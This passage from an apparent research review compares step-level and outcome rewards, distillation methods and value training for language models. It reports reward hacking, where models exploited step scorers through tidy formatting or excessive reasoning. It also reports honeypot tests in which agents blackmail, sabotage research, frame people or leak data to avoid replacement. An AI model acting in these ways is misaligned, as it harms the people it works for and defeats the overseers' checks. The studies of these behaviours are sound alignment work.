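*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to questions that require a chain of calls to tools such as web search and Python. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model generated the training attempts, and GPT-4o marked and rewrote the wrong steps. The outcome reward model learned to tell better whole attempts from worse ones, while the process reward model learned to do the same for single steps. The researchers trained both on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the data, then used them to choose among 30 attempts at each of 485 test questions.

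The process reward model did better with all four amounts of training data. With the full dataset, it chose a correct attempt 42.7% of the time, compared with 23.9% for the outcome reward model. When the attempts came from a version of Llama fine-tuned on the corrected examples, it reached 60.3%, a lead of about 11 points. Nath and colleagues don't calculate how much less data the process reward model needs. Each attempt supplies several step labels, so any reduction in the number of attempts needed would be larger than the reduction in labels.

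The process reward model's lead over the outcome reward model depends on how a developer combines the step scores. Ranking attempts by their highest step score gave the 60.3%. Using the average, minimum or product gave only 23% to 26%, well below the outcome reward model. The highest score tended to come late in an attempt, when a good step is close to a good outcome. Nath and colleagues apparently chose the highest-score rule based on its results on the test questions, which favors the process reward model.

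Finer labels also did worse. Each step consisted of a thought, a choice of tool and an input to that tool, and labeling the three parts separately lowered accuracy from 60.3% to 49.5%. The researchers suggest that the separate labels were noisier and left the model less freedom to learn what makes a whole step good.

Multiplying scores suits mathematics because one wrong step usually spoils a solution, but an agent (a model that acts through tools) can recover from a failed search. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with agents that analyze data. Such an agent may guess a column name, get an error message and correct itself. Step scorers built for general reasoning treated these attempts as failures, but missed code that ran without an error message and gave a wrong result. On one benchmark, a 72-billion-parameter scorer for mathematics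 chose correctly among 16 attempts 29.1% of the time, compared with 38.0% for majority voting.

Qiu and colleagues built a 4-billion-parameter scorer that can run code to check a step and gives half credit for correctable mistakes. The scorer reached 40.9%. Language models wrote its roughly 7,000 training examples, and the step labels matched human judgment in 86 of 100 spot checks.

### Step scores as rewards

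Several recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts each problem several times. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of 1.5 and the others get −0.5. Outcome rewards give every token in an attempt the same advantage, while step scores let the advantage vary from step to step.

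In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) show how step scores can go wrong. In one run, they replaced the answer check with the product of the scores from a published process reward model. Their own method, VeriGate, uses step scores only when every attempt at a problem fails. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 500 MATH problems.

| Reward | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
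|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 39.8 | 61.7 |
| Step scores only | 14.2 | 61.0 |
| VeriGate | 41.6 | 62.3 |

The small model had learned to exploit flaws in the scorer. Its solutions followed a tidy numbered format that the scorer rated highly, but their reasoning was wrong. The model trained on step scores alone averaged 0.51 from the scorer used in training, but only 0.03 from a second process reward model that played no part in training. The VeriGate model averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. A rising step score is evidence of better learning only if an independent measure, such as the number of correct answers or another scorer's ratings, also rises.

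Uesato and colleagues saw no such collapse when they trained further with a process reward model. They ran only five rounds and kept the best, which gave the model less chance to find flaws in the reward model. They also used the scores to choose which sampled steps the model would imitate.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) describes a training run in which a model first learned from step rewards and then exploited them. The 9-billion-parameter model was trained to edit film trailers, with 716 tasks and 50 updates. One commercial model judged each turn, and a different one helped grade the finished edit. At first, the step rewards improved the model's use of tools and encouraged it to inspect the footage. Later, step rewards kept rising while completed tasks and outcome scores fell, because the model had begun to reason at excessive length and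 make redundant tool calls.

Reducing the weight on step rewards to zero between updates 20 and 30 kept the early benefit. The final overall score was 0.447, compared with 0.413 for outcome rewards alone. With a fixed weight, the model did worse than with outcome rewards alone on three of the four kinds of task.

Qiu and colleagues also trained a data-analysis agent with their scorer. Half of the reward came from the outcome and half from the average step score, and the answer check overrode the step score on the last step. The agent reached 78.7% and 64.8% on two benchmarks, ahead of one trained on outcomes alone. After 200 updates, the outcome-only agent's attempts had become very similar and its reward had stopped rising, while the other agent kept exploring and improving. This is evidence that step scores can add to an outcome reward, but not that they can replace it. The experiment also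 doesn't measure whether step scores reduce the number of tasks or labels needed.

### Step rewards without step labels

A developer can also derive step rewards from outcomes. Two of the three common methods use the quantities that Jia and colleagues analyzed. Rollout estimates, which *MM-PRM* (2025) describes, label each step with the model's success rate when it continues from that step. With eight completions per step, a ten-step solution requires 80 extra continuations. Progress rewards use the step's advantage, which is how much the step changes that rate.

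Implicit process rewards avoid the extra completions. The developer trains a language model on outcome labels, defining the reward of a solution y as β log[π(y)/π₀(y)], as in DPO. This logarithm is a sum with one term per token, so adding up the terms within a step gives a reward for that step.

These methods use no human step labels, and *LeanPRM* (2026) presents much of this work as a way to reduce annotation. But for the same reason, the results can't show how many outcome labels a human step label is worth. The step rewards draw only on the answer checks and the model's existing abilities. When they work well, this suggests that outcomes already contained much of the useful information, as we would expect from the near-equivalence theorem.

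Rollout estimates overrate errors that the model can recover from, and they also give a correct step a low score if the model can't finish the problem. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), scorers based on rollout estimates and scorers based on progress rewards each ranked a correct step above an incorrect one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Progress rewards have a theoretical advantage in reinforcement learning, but that doesn't necessarily make them better at finding errors.

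### Learning to check steps from outcomes

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, found a more effective way to get a step checker from outcome labels. In their method, TIPS, a model reasons in writing about a solution, marks each step as right or wrong, and then judges the whole solution. It earns a reward of 1 if the final judgment is correct and 0 otherwise. The model gets no step labels, but if careful checking leads to better final judgments, training reinforces the checking too.

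The table compares scorers based on two versions of Qwen3-4B. The first score, from 0 to 100, measures how well a scorer finds the first error in a mathematical solution or recognizes that there is none. The second score is the percentage of correct answers when the scorer chooses among eight solutions. Majority voting gets 67.8 on the second score.

| Scorer | Outcome labels | Finding the first error | Choosing an answer |
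|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct version, no further training | 0 | 63.8 | 71.6 |
| Instruct version, implicit process rewards | 197,000 | 41.5 | 68.8 |
| Instruct version, TIPS | 3,200 | 77.7 | 72.8 |
| Thinking version, no further training | 0 | 60.3 | 72.8 |
| Thinking version, TIPS | 3,200 | 85.2 | 73.3 |

TIPS did better than implicit process rewards with about a sixtieth of the labels. This comparison doesn't measure the value of finer supervision, because both methods used outcome labels and the untrained model already beat implicit rewards. The main difference is that TIPS lets the model reason before it judges. When Fan and colleagues made the model judge without reasoning first, training raised its error-finding score by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it reasoned. A scorer trained on rollout estimates also did slightly worse than the untrained model, scoring 61.7 for finding errors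 and 69.2 for choosing answers.

TIPS improved the thinking version by 25 points at finding errors but by only half a point at choosing answers. It would therefore help someone who needs a list of mistakes much more than someone who needs a correct answer.

Fan and colleagues explain the effect with a lower bound on how much the written reasoning Z reveals about the correct step labels Y:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

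R is the model's internal representation before it reasons, and D is the correct verdict on the whole solution. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the verdict before reasoning. The second depends on P_e, the error rate of the final judgments, and the third is the uncertainty that would remain if all the step labels were known. If the two verdicts are equally likely before reasoning, 5% of the final judgments are wrong, and 0.1 bits of uncertainty would remain, the reasoning must contain at least 1 − 0.29 − 0.1 ≈ 0.6 bits of information about the steps.

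This guarantee is weak because the bound can never exceed 1 bit, while identifying one wrong step among ten takes 3.3 bits. The bound shows that reliable verdicts require some information about the steps, but not that the model will locate the error. The strong results must therefore depend on how pretrained models reason.

The researchers name four conditions under which the method should fail:

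- The model can guess the verdict without checking the steps.
- Training doesn't make its verdicts more accurate.
- The correctness of the steps doesn't determine the outcome.
- The starting model is too weak to reason faithfully about each step.

In the experiments, an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly got better at judging whole solutions, but its ability to find errors peaked early and then declined, which suggests it had learned a shortcut. A version of the same model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 improved at both. In tests with tool-using agents, the method raised accuracy at finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on average. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, in which case there may be no wrong step to find.

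### Hard problems and long tasks

In theory, step rewards should help most when a model almost never succeeds, as in the combination lock example. With GRPO, if every attempt at a problem fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the outcome reward. The smaller model of Agrawal and colleagues failed every attempt on 46% of MATH problems before training, and on 83% of problems in a harder collection.

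VeriGate applies step scores only to those problems, so the scores can't override an answer check that distinguishes good attempts from bad. Each step receives credit for its own score and those of all later steps. Average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger one. The abstract reports gains of about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of relative changes, and much of the 20% comes from one benchmark where accuracy rose from 15% to 28%.

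These gains are far smaller than those in the lock example, where a light reliably confirms each correct digit. The learned scorer was less reliable on hard problems, where it gave low scores to many correct solutions. Step rewards are most useful on problems a model can't yet solve, but scorers are most likely to be wrong there.

Theory also predicts that step labels help more on long tasks, since the effect of an early mistake on the outcome can fade over many later steps. Zhao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On the longest editing task, which took more than 60 turns on average, outcome rewards raised the score from 0.152 to 0.201, and adding step rewards with a decaying weight raised it to 0.293. On the three shorter tasks, which took 30 to 40 turns, step rewards improved on outcome rewards by at most about 10%. But the long task had only 26 test examples, and its outcome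 score came entirely from model judges, whereas two of the shorter tasks had exact checks. The larger gain could therefore be due to the kind of task or the quality of its outcome reward rather than its length.

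## Experiments with written feedback and word-by-word teaching

A step scorer rates each step with a single number. Feedback can also be text, such as a sentence, an error message or a worked solution, which a language model can read without special training. That makes privileged information more promising for language models than it was in the reruns by Provodin and colleagues, where the teachers had to learn from scratch what the extra data meant.

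### A stronger model grades every token

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher grades them token by token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) uses this procedure:

1. The student answers a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability that it would have given to each token, based on the text before it.
3. Each token's reward is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
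4. Training makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

If the student assigns a token a probability of 50% and the teacher assigns it 5%, the reward is ln(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3. If their probabilities match, the reward is zero. In one example, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The tokens that began the mistaken phrases received the largest penalties. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it followed predictably from the text before it.

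To compare this method with outcome rewards, Thinking Machines Lab first trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on mathematics problems with ordinary reinforcement learning, which took 70 steps. It then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the original, which reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps. The lab estimates that teaching the copy took 7 to 10 times fewer training steps and 50 to 100 times less computing.

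But this teacher existed only because of the 70 steps of reinforcement learning, so a developer without a teacher would have to run both stages. The experiment shows that a model learns a known skill from token grades much faster than it discovers that skill from outcome rewards. The lab similarly explains that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy. The same caution applies to figures the lab cites from the developers of Qwen3, who already had a teacher. Their model scored 67.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, and 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation from that teacher.

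The lab also compared on-policy distillation with imitation of solutions written by a stronger model. Distillation raised a model's AIME score from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. By extrapolation, imitation would have needed about 1.6 million more prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computing for the same gain. Both methods provide a signal for every token, so the saving comes from correcting the model's own text, not from more detailed supervision.

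In another run, the student made 5,120 graded attempts at a single mathematics problem and roughly matched its teacher's AIME score. Training took far fewer problems, but the information came from the teacher's grades, so the number of problems is a poor measure of how much supervision the student received.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that a teacher model, even one with higher scores, helps a student only if the two have compatible ways of thinking and the teacher offers abilities that the student did not encounter in training.

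### One model as both teacher and student

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, removed the need for a stronger model. Their method, SDPO, works as follows:

1. The model attempts a task, and the environment returns feedback, such as an error message from a program.
2. The same model receives the task again with the feedback added to its prompt. It does not write a new answer. It only recomputes the probability of each token in the old one.
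3. Training moves the model's predictions without the feedback toward its predictions with it.

In their example, the model writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is that the list should not include n. With this feedback in the prompt, the model assigns lower probability to the few tokens that set the end of the range and hardly changes the probabilities of the rest. The feedback acts as privileged information, as in generalized distillation, except that the teacher can already interpret it.

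The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems. Training used about half of each problem's unit tests, and the final score used all of them. SDPO reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO, the outcome-only method. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. Both methods used the same problems, so SDPO reduced the number of attempts needed but not the number of problems.

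When the researchers averaged the token signals into one number per answer, SDPO still beat GRPO, so the feedback helped even without locating the error. Using separate signals for each token helped more. When they varied the feedback, accuracy after 60 steps was 39.9% with only the program's output, 42.6% with only a correct solution that the model itself had found, and 48.3% with both.

In tests on science questions and tool use, where the environment reported only whether an attempt succeeded, SDPO gave the teacher one of the model's own successful attempts, so the correct solutions required no extra labels. SDPO's average accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, although GRPO did better in biology after five hours of training. Part of the benefit therefore comes from using outcome labels more fully, as with step rewards derived from outcomes.

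Written feedback can also help before the first success, when outcome rewards provide no learning signal. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on nine programming problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model. SDPO also reached a 22% chance of success in about a third as many attempts. The original model solved almost none of these problems in one try even with feedback in its prompt, so the teacher's token grades were useful before the teacher could write a correct answer.

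Word-by-word teaching loses its advantage when the teacher is weak. SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Mixing in the outcome reward made training more reliable for a very small model but slightly reduced the gain for a larger one.

### Does the teacher need the right solution?

In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a worked solution to each mathematics problem. The student wrote one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each, making its token limit per problem 125 times as high. At its best checkpoint, the self-taught 8-billion-parameter model averaged 64.8% on three competitions, compared with 64.0% for GRPO at its best and 61.8% before training. The method reduces the amount of generated text but requires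 worked solutions, whereas GRPO needs only the final answers.

It also may not come from the solutions. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) reports a placebo control in which the teacher received a solution to a different problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-4B with its long chain of thought switched off.

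| What the teacher received | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.2 | 21.1 |
| Solution to the same problem | 30.8 | 23.1 |
| Solutions to other problems | 31.5 | 30.6 |
| One fixed solution throughout | 35.8 | 31.9 |
| The same fixed solution with an error | 36.0 | 34.9 |
| Final answer only | 18.7 | 17.9 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7 | 20.2 |
| Solution to 1 + 1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

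Showing the teacher a single faulty solution to an unrelated algebra problem worked at least as well as showing it the correct solution to each problem. The physics and 1 + 1 results show that the choice of text still matters. The most likely explanation is that a substantial mathematical example leads the teacher to reason in a better style, which the student then copies. Each condition had only one training run, so the small differences between the successful conditions may be noise.

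Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found another source of the gains. Qwen3 models can think at length before answering or skip this stage, and the largest improvements came when the teacher had thinking switched on and the student had it off. In that setup, students whose teacher saw only the problem did better than students whose teacher also saw the solution, by 15.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model.

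A teacher that can use the solution to finish a problem correctly may still be poor at grading other attempts. Having the solution raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 1% to 64% on problems it had failed 12 times. But when asked whether a partial attempt was correct so far, teachers with the solution caught only 13% to 26% of the faulty ones.

Giving the teacher solutions did help in one version of the method, which discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone. With thinking on for both teacher and student, models trained this way finished 0.7 to 1.9 points above the starting models, while those trained with ordinary self-distillation finished 1.9 to 3.6 points below. Without the solution, the teacher would have been identical to the student at the start and provided nothing to learn from, so this small gain must depend on the solutions.

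Self-distillation can fail even with an excellent teacher, because the student will not have the teacher's privileged information later. Suppose half the people who ask a question want a short answer, half want a long one, and only the teacher knows which. The student can at best learn to give each kind half the time. *OGLS-SD* (2026) states more generally that the student's optimum is an average over all the teachers it might have had. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) argues that privileged information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution, since the student may memorize it, which would make an error message safer than a worked solution.

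### Hints that disappear during training

The student can also see the extra information directly, as long as training gradually removes it. Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025), in *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, call this context-enhanced learning and connect it to Vapnik's framework. The extra information appears in the prompt, but the loss covers only the response, so the student is never trained to reproduce that information.

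Their task was an artificial translation that passes a string of characters through five phrasebooks in turn. The model had to produce the final string without writing out the intermediate ones. In training, the prompt included the phrasebook entries needed for each string, but the researchers deleted a random share of them, which rose from zero to 100% over the first 60% of training.

When tested without phrasebooks, the model needed about a tenth as many examples as one trained only on inputs and final strings, a saving in examples and not just in attempts. Incorrect phrasebook entries, used as a placebo, gave no benefit. In two other controls, a model that always had the full hints could not translate without them, and a model that had not first learned to use phrasebooks learned nothing from them.

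Zhu and colleagues also proved a much larger gap in a simplified model. With n characters in each alphabet and d phrasebooks, ordinary gradient training on inputs and final strings needs at least n^(cd) examples, for some constant c. With hints, a search method needs on the order of n⁶ d log d examples. Going from 10 to 20 phrasebooks squares the lower bound for training without hints but multiplies the figure with hints by only about 2.6. An error in the output can be traced to a missing entry if it is the only one missing, but if all are missing, the learner can't tell which of them caused the error.

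This is close to an ideal case because the hints stated the complete rule. The tenfold saving also doesn't count the earlier training that taught the model to use phrasebooks.

### Rewriting the instructions

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, leave the model's weights unchanged and improve its instructions instead:

1. Run the current instructions on a few training tasks.
2. Collect the model's reasoning, the results from its tools, the scores and any written feedback, such as a list of failed requirements.
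3. Have a language model diagnose the failures and rewrite the instructions.
4. If the new version scores better on the same tasks, keep it and test it on a validation set.
5. Choose the next version to revise from those that hold the top score on at least one validation task.

The table compares GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts for every task.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
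|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Checking claims (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Delegating work privately (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Other mathematics (LiveBench) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

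The paper's headline claim is that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. This figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best instructions after 678 rollouts. But GRPO finished below the untrained model on that task, so GEPA was being compared with a baseline that had learned nothing useful. On AIME, where GRPO improved the model most, GEPA did worse than GRPO. The privacy task is stronger evidence, because GRPO clearly improved the model there and GEPA gained almost twice as much with a tenth of the rollouts.

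GEPA used most of its rollouts to choose between versions on the validation set, and only 79 to 737 on the training tasks that supplied written feedback. So few are probably enough partly because new instructions only have to direct abilities the model already has. This could also explain the weaker result on AIME, if harder mathematics requires changes that instructions can't make.

### Feedback about preferences and conduct

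Nearly all these savings concern mathematics, programming and other skills with checkable answers, so they don't show that written feedback reduces the number of human judgments needed to teach a model honesty or tact. Ye and Benton's factors of 3 and 10, for stories and research plans, are more relevant, but their expert feedback came from a model.

The privacy task is the closest to a test of conduct that includes an outcome-only baseline. Thinking Machines Lab also used distillation to restore instruction following in Qwen3-8B. Training the model on company documents, mixed with chat data, had lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model raised the score to 83% without any loss of the new knowledge. This experiment had no outcome-reward baseline, and the teacher already had the desired behavior.

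*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applied self-distillation to 14,000 real conversations, using each user's next message as feedback. If a user asks for only yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, training makes the extra words less likely. Training raised Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a model judges answers to general requests, from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following instructions from 83.9% to 85.0%. Qwen3-4B's win rate rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its performance on difficult mathematics and programming requests fell slightly.

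These experiments compare models before and after training, but none trained a model on preferences for the same conversations, so they don't measure how much data was saved. They do show that ordinary replies contain usable information about what people want, without any labeling.

Users' feedback can also be wrong. Hübotter and colleagues warn that a model may not learn from misleading feedback, which is harder to detect when no program can check the answer. If a user wrongly claims that the Sun has no effect on the tides, a teacher that accepts the claim will lower the probability of the true sentence, and the student will learn the error in training.

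## Experiments on teaching values with and without reasons

Developers want a model to stay honest and avoid harm in situations that no training example covers. Examples of good behavior may not be enough, because any set of examples fits more than one rule. Suppose an AI agent refuses to sabotage a rival system in each of 10,000 training transcripts. A model that imitates them could learn that sabotage is wrong, that it should ignore everything outside its assigned task, or that it should hold back whenever an email warns that rule-breakers lose their jobs. If every transcript contains such an email, all three rules fit the transcripts equally well, but they lead to different behavior when the agent could blackmail someone and there is no warning email.

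Bayes' rule describes the problem for an ideal learner:

odds between two rules after training = odds before training × P(examples | rule 1) / P(examples | rule 2).

If both rules predict every example equally well, the last fraction is 1 and no number of examples will change the odds. More examples of the same kind can't replace the missing information, so there may be no saving factor to calculate.

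Including a reason in an example can change the odds that a model learns the intended rule, because the reason adds text to predict that is more likely under some rules than others. A separate document that explains the intended value can change those odds before the model sees any examples.

### Agents that learned to name the right feature

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) built this kind of ambiguity into a simple game. An agent moved around a room and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out among several objects. In training, the correct object differed from the others in all of color, shape and texture, so any one of these features was enough to identify it. In the test, one object had a unique color, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture.

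Agents trained only on rewards tended to choose by color, the easiest feature to learn. Other agents also had to predict a short explanation that always mentioned the same feature, such as shape. When tested without explanations, these agents chose by the explained feature more than 85% of the time, although the rewards had not favored it. Each condition had three training runs.

In related versions of the game, explanations drawn at random from other rooms gave no benefit, so the content of the explanations mattered. Showing the agent the explanation instead of making it predict one didn't help either, perhaps because an agent can more easily ignore an input. As in the robot experiments with large red boxes, the explanations named exactly the feature that the researchers wanted the agent to use. A program generated them throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show how many human explanations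 an agent would need.

### Refusals with more and less ethical reasoning

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) studies a similar ambiguity in Anthropic's Claude models. The main tests are honeypots, fictional scenarios that tempt an agent to do something harmful. In one, an agent reads company emails and learns that the employee who plans to wipe the agent is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In the other two, the agent has a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over the three tests. Its pretraining data did not include Anthropic's published work on these scenarios, which came out after pretraining ended.

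The researchers generated new dilemmas with a similar structure and had Claude respond. A judge model kept only transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Training Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate about 10,000 of these transcripts (30 million tokens) lowered misbehavior only to 15%.

The researchers then sampled responses with an extra instruction in the prompt. The most effective version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned only from the responses, which discussed ethics more. Misbehavior fell to about 3%.

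| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehavior (%) |
|---|---|
| None of the data below | 22 |
| Test-like dilemmas, good actions (30 million tokens) | 15 |
| Test-like dilemmas, good actions with more ethical reasoning (about 30 million tokens) | 3 |
| Test-like dilemmas with more ethical reasoning (85 million tokens) | 1 |
| Advice on users' dilemmas (3 million tokens) | 1 |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, without the final rewriting step | 19 |

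The fall from 15% to 3% is the study's best evidence that reasons matter, because both datasets contained the same kind of dilemma and the assistant resisted temptation in both. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference either, since the researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the measurements with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset.

Even so, the experiment compares more ethical reasoning with less, since responses produced without the extra instruction can also give reasons. In one of these, an assistant that inspects fishing boats lists a rival system's failures at length, then refuses to sabotage it because that would compromise its integrity. In a transcript produced with the instruction, the assistant lists its objections to falsifying data and plans to raise its complaint through proper channels. The second response gives better reasons, but it also shows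 a better alternative to sabotage. A placebo control could have added equally long discussions of something unrelated to ethics.

The model's responses in the tests suggest how the reasons help. Before training, when the model chose blackmail, it often called it an ethical gray area. After training on advice about ethical dilemmas, the model compared its options in writing and rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic principles. If that comparison determines what the model does, the reasons work like the intermediate steps of a mathematical solution. The reasons would help less if the model had already decided and the text only justified its choice.

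This experiment doesn't give a saving factor, because Kutasov and colleagues don't report how many transcripts with little ethical reasoning it would take to reach 3%. Perhaps no number would be enough, if adding more would leave the same ambiguity.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

In the second kind of training data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one conversation, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network to let automated defenses affect without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, suggests different levels of approval for different risks, and says operations staff and executives should be involved in the decision.

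Training on three million tokens of such advice worked as well on the honeypots as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, a 28-fold reduction in data. This reduction is weak evidence about the value of reasons, because the 85 million tokens also came from the version with more ethical reasoning. The two datasets differ in who faces the dilemma, what the conversations are about and how Claude wrote the responses.

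Such changes can affect results on their own. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took chat exercises designed to train harmless behavior and added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that the model didn't need. The users' requests stayed the same, but the model improved faster on the honeypots.

The saving also depends on whether it is measured in tokens or conversations. The test-like transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens. If the advice conversations averaged half that length, the saving in conversations would be 14-fold.

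The quality of the advice made a much larger difference than its format. Claude drafted each response under an instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. It then rewrote the response with the relevant part of the constitution in view. The full process reduced misbehavior from 22% to 1%, but without the rewrite it was still 19%. Skipping an earlier step that made the users' questions more realistic raised misbehavior only to 2%, a difference within the margin of error.

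The drafts were also advice about ethical dilemmas, and they probably contained reasons. If so, the reasons had to express the intended values well, not just be present. The rewriting could also have changed the recommendations, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons either.

Automated audits, which cover many kinds of misbehavior besides the three in the honeypots, gave a better indication of whether the training had taught a value. Training on test-like dilemmas nearly eliminated misbehavior in the honeypots but did not reduce it in the audits. The model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall audit score of the experimental models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

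Training on test-like examples can be misleading as well as inefficient, because the model may stop failing the test while the broader problem remains. A developer who looked only at the honeypot results would judge 85 million tokens of dilemmas and 3 million tokens of advice to be equally good.

### Documents that explain the intended values

A developer can explain values in separate documents instead of putting a reason in every example. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. With a large set of documents and an emphasis on stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the texts were not about blackmail. Models trained on the documents kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning on harmless behavior.

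The documents required far more text than the advice. One set of more than 300 million tokens lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. The two methods started from different models, so their token counts aren't directly comparable. It is also unclear how much the reasons in the stories contributed. The researchers wrote many of the stories to show an AI character thinking in a healthy way, but they acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked.

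Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested more directly whether documents determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. A model spec is a written description of how a model should behave. Their method has two stages:

1. After pretraining, train the model on varied, machine-written documents that discuss the spec.
2. Train it to imitate conversations in which an assistant follows the spec.

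In their simplest experiment, the conversations expressed preferences about cheese, such as for cream cheese over Brie. One spec attributed these preferences to a belief that things should be affordable, and the other to a liking for American things. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations. The first model came to prefer cheaper options in areas such as art and transportation. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both models were trained on extra documents, so the extra text alone can't explain the difference. The result held on average over four training runs.

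A more realistic experiment used honeypots in which an email agent learns that it may be replaced and can protect itself by, for example, leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The example conversations were single exchanges without tools.

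The main baseline was the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about its written rules before answering. This baseline used example conversations with a chain of thought but no documents. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model misbehaved.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68 | 54 |
| Conversations with a chain of thought | 48 | 14 |
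| Documents, then conversations with a chain of thought | 5 | 7 |

The baseline already contained reasons, since the chain of thought discussed the spec. The documents added more explanation and improved both models, but Qwen2.5 gained far more. Li and colleagues also found that training on the documents and then on conversations without a chain of thought worked better than the baseline. The tests differed in form from the conversations but overlapped with them in subject. The researchers wrote the spec to address self-preservation, which the tests measured, so the experiment doesn't show that the documents would improve behavior on other subjects.

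### How much fine-tuning data the documents replace

Li and colleagues also varied the number of example conversations from 1,250 to 80,000, with the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many conversations to reach similar performance. Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth as many when the conversations had no chain of thought and a tenth as many when they did. These ratios directly measure the reduction in conversations needed, but each data point came from a single training run.

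The factors also leave out the 41 million tokens of documents. If each conversation has 1,000 tokens, 80,000 conversations contain 80 million tokens, while 2,000 conversations plus the documents contain 43 million. A 40-fold reduction in conversations would then be less than a twofold reduction in total text. A developer can reuse the documents for later training but must write new ones if the spec changes.

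Neither count measures human effort, because a model can write both the documents and the conversations, and people contribute mainly by writing and checking the spec. A method that needs fewer conversations may therefore reduce computing time without reducing the number of human judgments required.

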